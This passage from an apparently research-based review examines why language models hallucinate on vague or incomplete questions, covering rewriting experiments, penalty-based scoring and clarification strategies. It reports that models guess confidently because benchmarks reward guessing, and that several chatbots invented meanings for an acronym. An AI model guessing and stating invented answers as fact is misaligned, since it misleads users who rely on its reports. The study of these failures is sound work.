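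Across the whole collection, longer questions tended to be less risky, but among open-ended questions without a passage, risk rose with length. Vague wording mattered most in short, open-ended questions. This suggests that shortness alone is a poor predictor of errors, and that the information a short question contains matters more.

None of this shows that vague wording caused the errors. People may word questions about obscure subjects more vaguely, and models know less about those subjects. Weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. An answer based on another reasonable reading of a vague question could also count as a hallucination. Watson and colleagues describe their results as "at best, quasi-causal evidence".

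Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, came closer to testing the cause by rewriting vague questions. Their title is a question from Natural Questions that doesn't specify the championship, the year, or what counts as rich. The expected answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

A small model classified 3,824 questions from four datasets. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions as underspecified and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. These shares are rough estimates, because the classifier was right on only 77% of 150 questions an expert had checked. Either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions, and the other of the two answered them without a passage. The table shows F1 scores before and after rewriting.

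| Dataset | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues point out that these gains are an upper limit because the rewriting model was given the correct answers. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can hint at an answer without sharing any of its words. For example, a model given the answer "Manchester City" can add details that fit only that club. The researchers also rewrote only the questions that the classifier had flagged. If rewriting clear questions the same way raised scores as much, hints would be the likelier explanation.

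The experiment by Sadi and colleagues is stronger evidence of causation, because the complete and incomplete versions of each question differ only in the missing information and have the same expected answer. Its weakness, which both of these studies share, is that an answer can be correct under another reading of the question and still count as wrong.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models may guess because common tests reward it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) start from the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer, "I don't know" or a clarifying question such as "Which Roosevelt?" Even a model with only a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing.

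On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, and GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors. Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may choose models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

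A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and an abstention scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, answering gains 0.6 points on average. For a penalty of L points, the threshold is L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

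For an incomplete question, the probability p that the model's answer is correct depends on how likely it is to have guessed the intended meaning and how likely it is to know the fact. If 90% of people who ask about Roosevelt's birth mean Franklin, and the model is 95% sure of his birth year, p is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the model should answer. If only 60% mean Franklin, p falls to 0.57, and it is better to ask which Roosevelt the user means, even though the model is just as sure of the year.

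Sadi and colleagues' results can be scored by the same rule. Under ordinary scoring, the replies to incomplete questions earn 226 points, while a model that always asked for clarification would earn none. With a penalty of 3, the replies score 226 − 3 × 245 = −509, so always asking would have been much better. The replies to complete questions also score below zero (−394). The models had no reason to expect a penalty, so these figures illustrate the scoring rule but don't fairly measure how well the models can adapt.

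Kalai and colleagues did tell models the rule. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated the reward for abstaining, which they set to match different penalties. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right.

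This argument fits what Sadi and colleagues observed, but they didn't vary how the models were trained or scored, so their study can't show that scoring caused the guessing. The theory also doesn't fully cover incomplete questions. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error because the prompt and reply alone don't show that anything went wrong.

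### Errors that another wording corrects

Rewording a question can help show whether a model lacks a fact or merely failed to retrieve it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed separating two kinds of error. If at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

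The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using about ten paraphrases of each question. For 62% of the errors, the model answered another version correctly, while 36% of errors persisted across all versions. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, the share of persistent errors fell to 4% and the share with expressed doubt rose to 32%.

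That change comes partly from the definitions, because a single "I don't know" in any version moves an error out of the persistent group. Similarly, a single right answer makes an error a semantic illusion, so lucky guesses can count here too, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. For errors that another wording could correct, the median share of paraphrases that got a right answer was only about 17% with Gemma and 13% with Llama.

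The distinction between wording-dependent and persistent errors still helped predict which remedies would work. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the wording-dependent errors they detected, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

The best warning sign also depended on the kind of error. Methods that relied on how uncertain an answer sounded were worst at detecting persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal calculations detected these errors best. An unhedged answer is therefore little reassurance that the model is right, though Kim and colleagues tested only two fairly small models.

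Their test needs to start from a complete question. No faithful paraphrase of "Of which tribe was this chief?" mentions Geronimo, so a model might get every version wrong even if it would answer "Apache" when given his name. The errors would look like a lack of knowledge, although the question left out the name. A tester should therefore ask the complete question first, and paraphrase the incomplete one only if the model answers correctly.

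### Asking, stating an assumption and rewriting

The results of Sadi and colleagues allow an estimate of how much asking for clarification could help. The models gave no answer to 239 incomplete questions, nearly always because they asked for clarification. The published counts imply that the models answered about 123 of these questions correctly when they were complete. If people had supplied the missing referent for all 239, correct answers would have risen from 226 to about 349, or from 32% to 49% of all questions. If the models had asked every time and received the referent, they would have matched their 59.9% on complete questions.

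This assumes that people reply to the model's question and that the model then does as well as if it had received the full question from the start. Always asking would also have delayed the 226 answers that were right anyway.

Stating an assumption avoids the delay of asking a clarifying question. It doesn't make the answer more likely to be the one users wanted, so the benefit depends on whether they read the assumption and correct it if it's wrong. Sadi and colleagues counted how often models stated an assumption, but their study had no users to respond.

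A chatbot can note that a question is ambiguous and still invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT replied that the meaning depended on context, then gave an invented one, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", as one of the most common meanings. Claude and DeepSeek invented others.

A third remedy is to have one model rewrite the question using background information before another answers it. In March 2026, Majurski and Matuszek tested this in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* with 19 models and a range of datasets. They removed the answers from the background texts and showed the answering models only the rewritten questions. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on average. On a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark,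 GPT-5 mini's score rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

The gains are hard to interpret because the rewriting model received the correct answer along with the background texts, which contained no answers. For example, one question asked what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewrite asked which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. The background text says only that the crystals are used in lasers, so the reference to the spectrum probably came from the answer. Another model discarded rewrites that seemed to give away more than the original question, but it could have missed hints like this one.

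In everyday use, the rewriting model won't have the correct answer, so the gains would probably be smaller. Background information also doesn't always show what the user meant. A search for "when was Roosevelt born" will probably return Franklin, so if the user meant Theodore, the rewritten question would be precise but about the wrong man.

Majurski and Matuszek also compared rewritten questions with original questions that came with the same background text. Rewriting was better by about 13 points on average, but it had no consistent advantage on Humanity's Last Exam or on the newly generated question sets. For the hardest questions, giving the model the background text may work about as well as rewriting.

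The gain disappeared when one model had to rewrite the question and answer it in a single step. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the two tasks need to be separate because they compete for the model's attention. But showing a model the answer before it responds would defeat the purpose of the test, so the gain may have disappeared because the rewriting no longer drew on the answer. Repeating the two-step version without showing the rewriting model any answers would settle which explanation is right.
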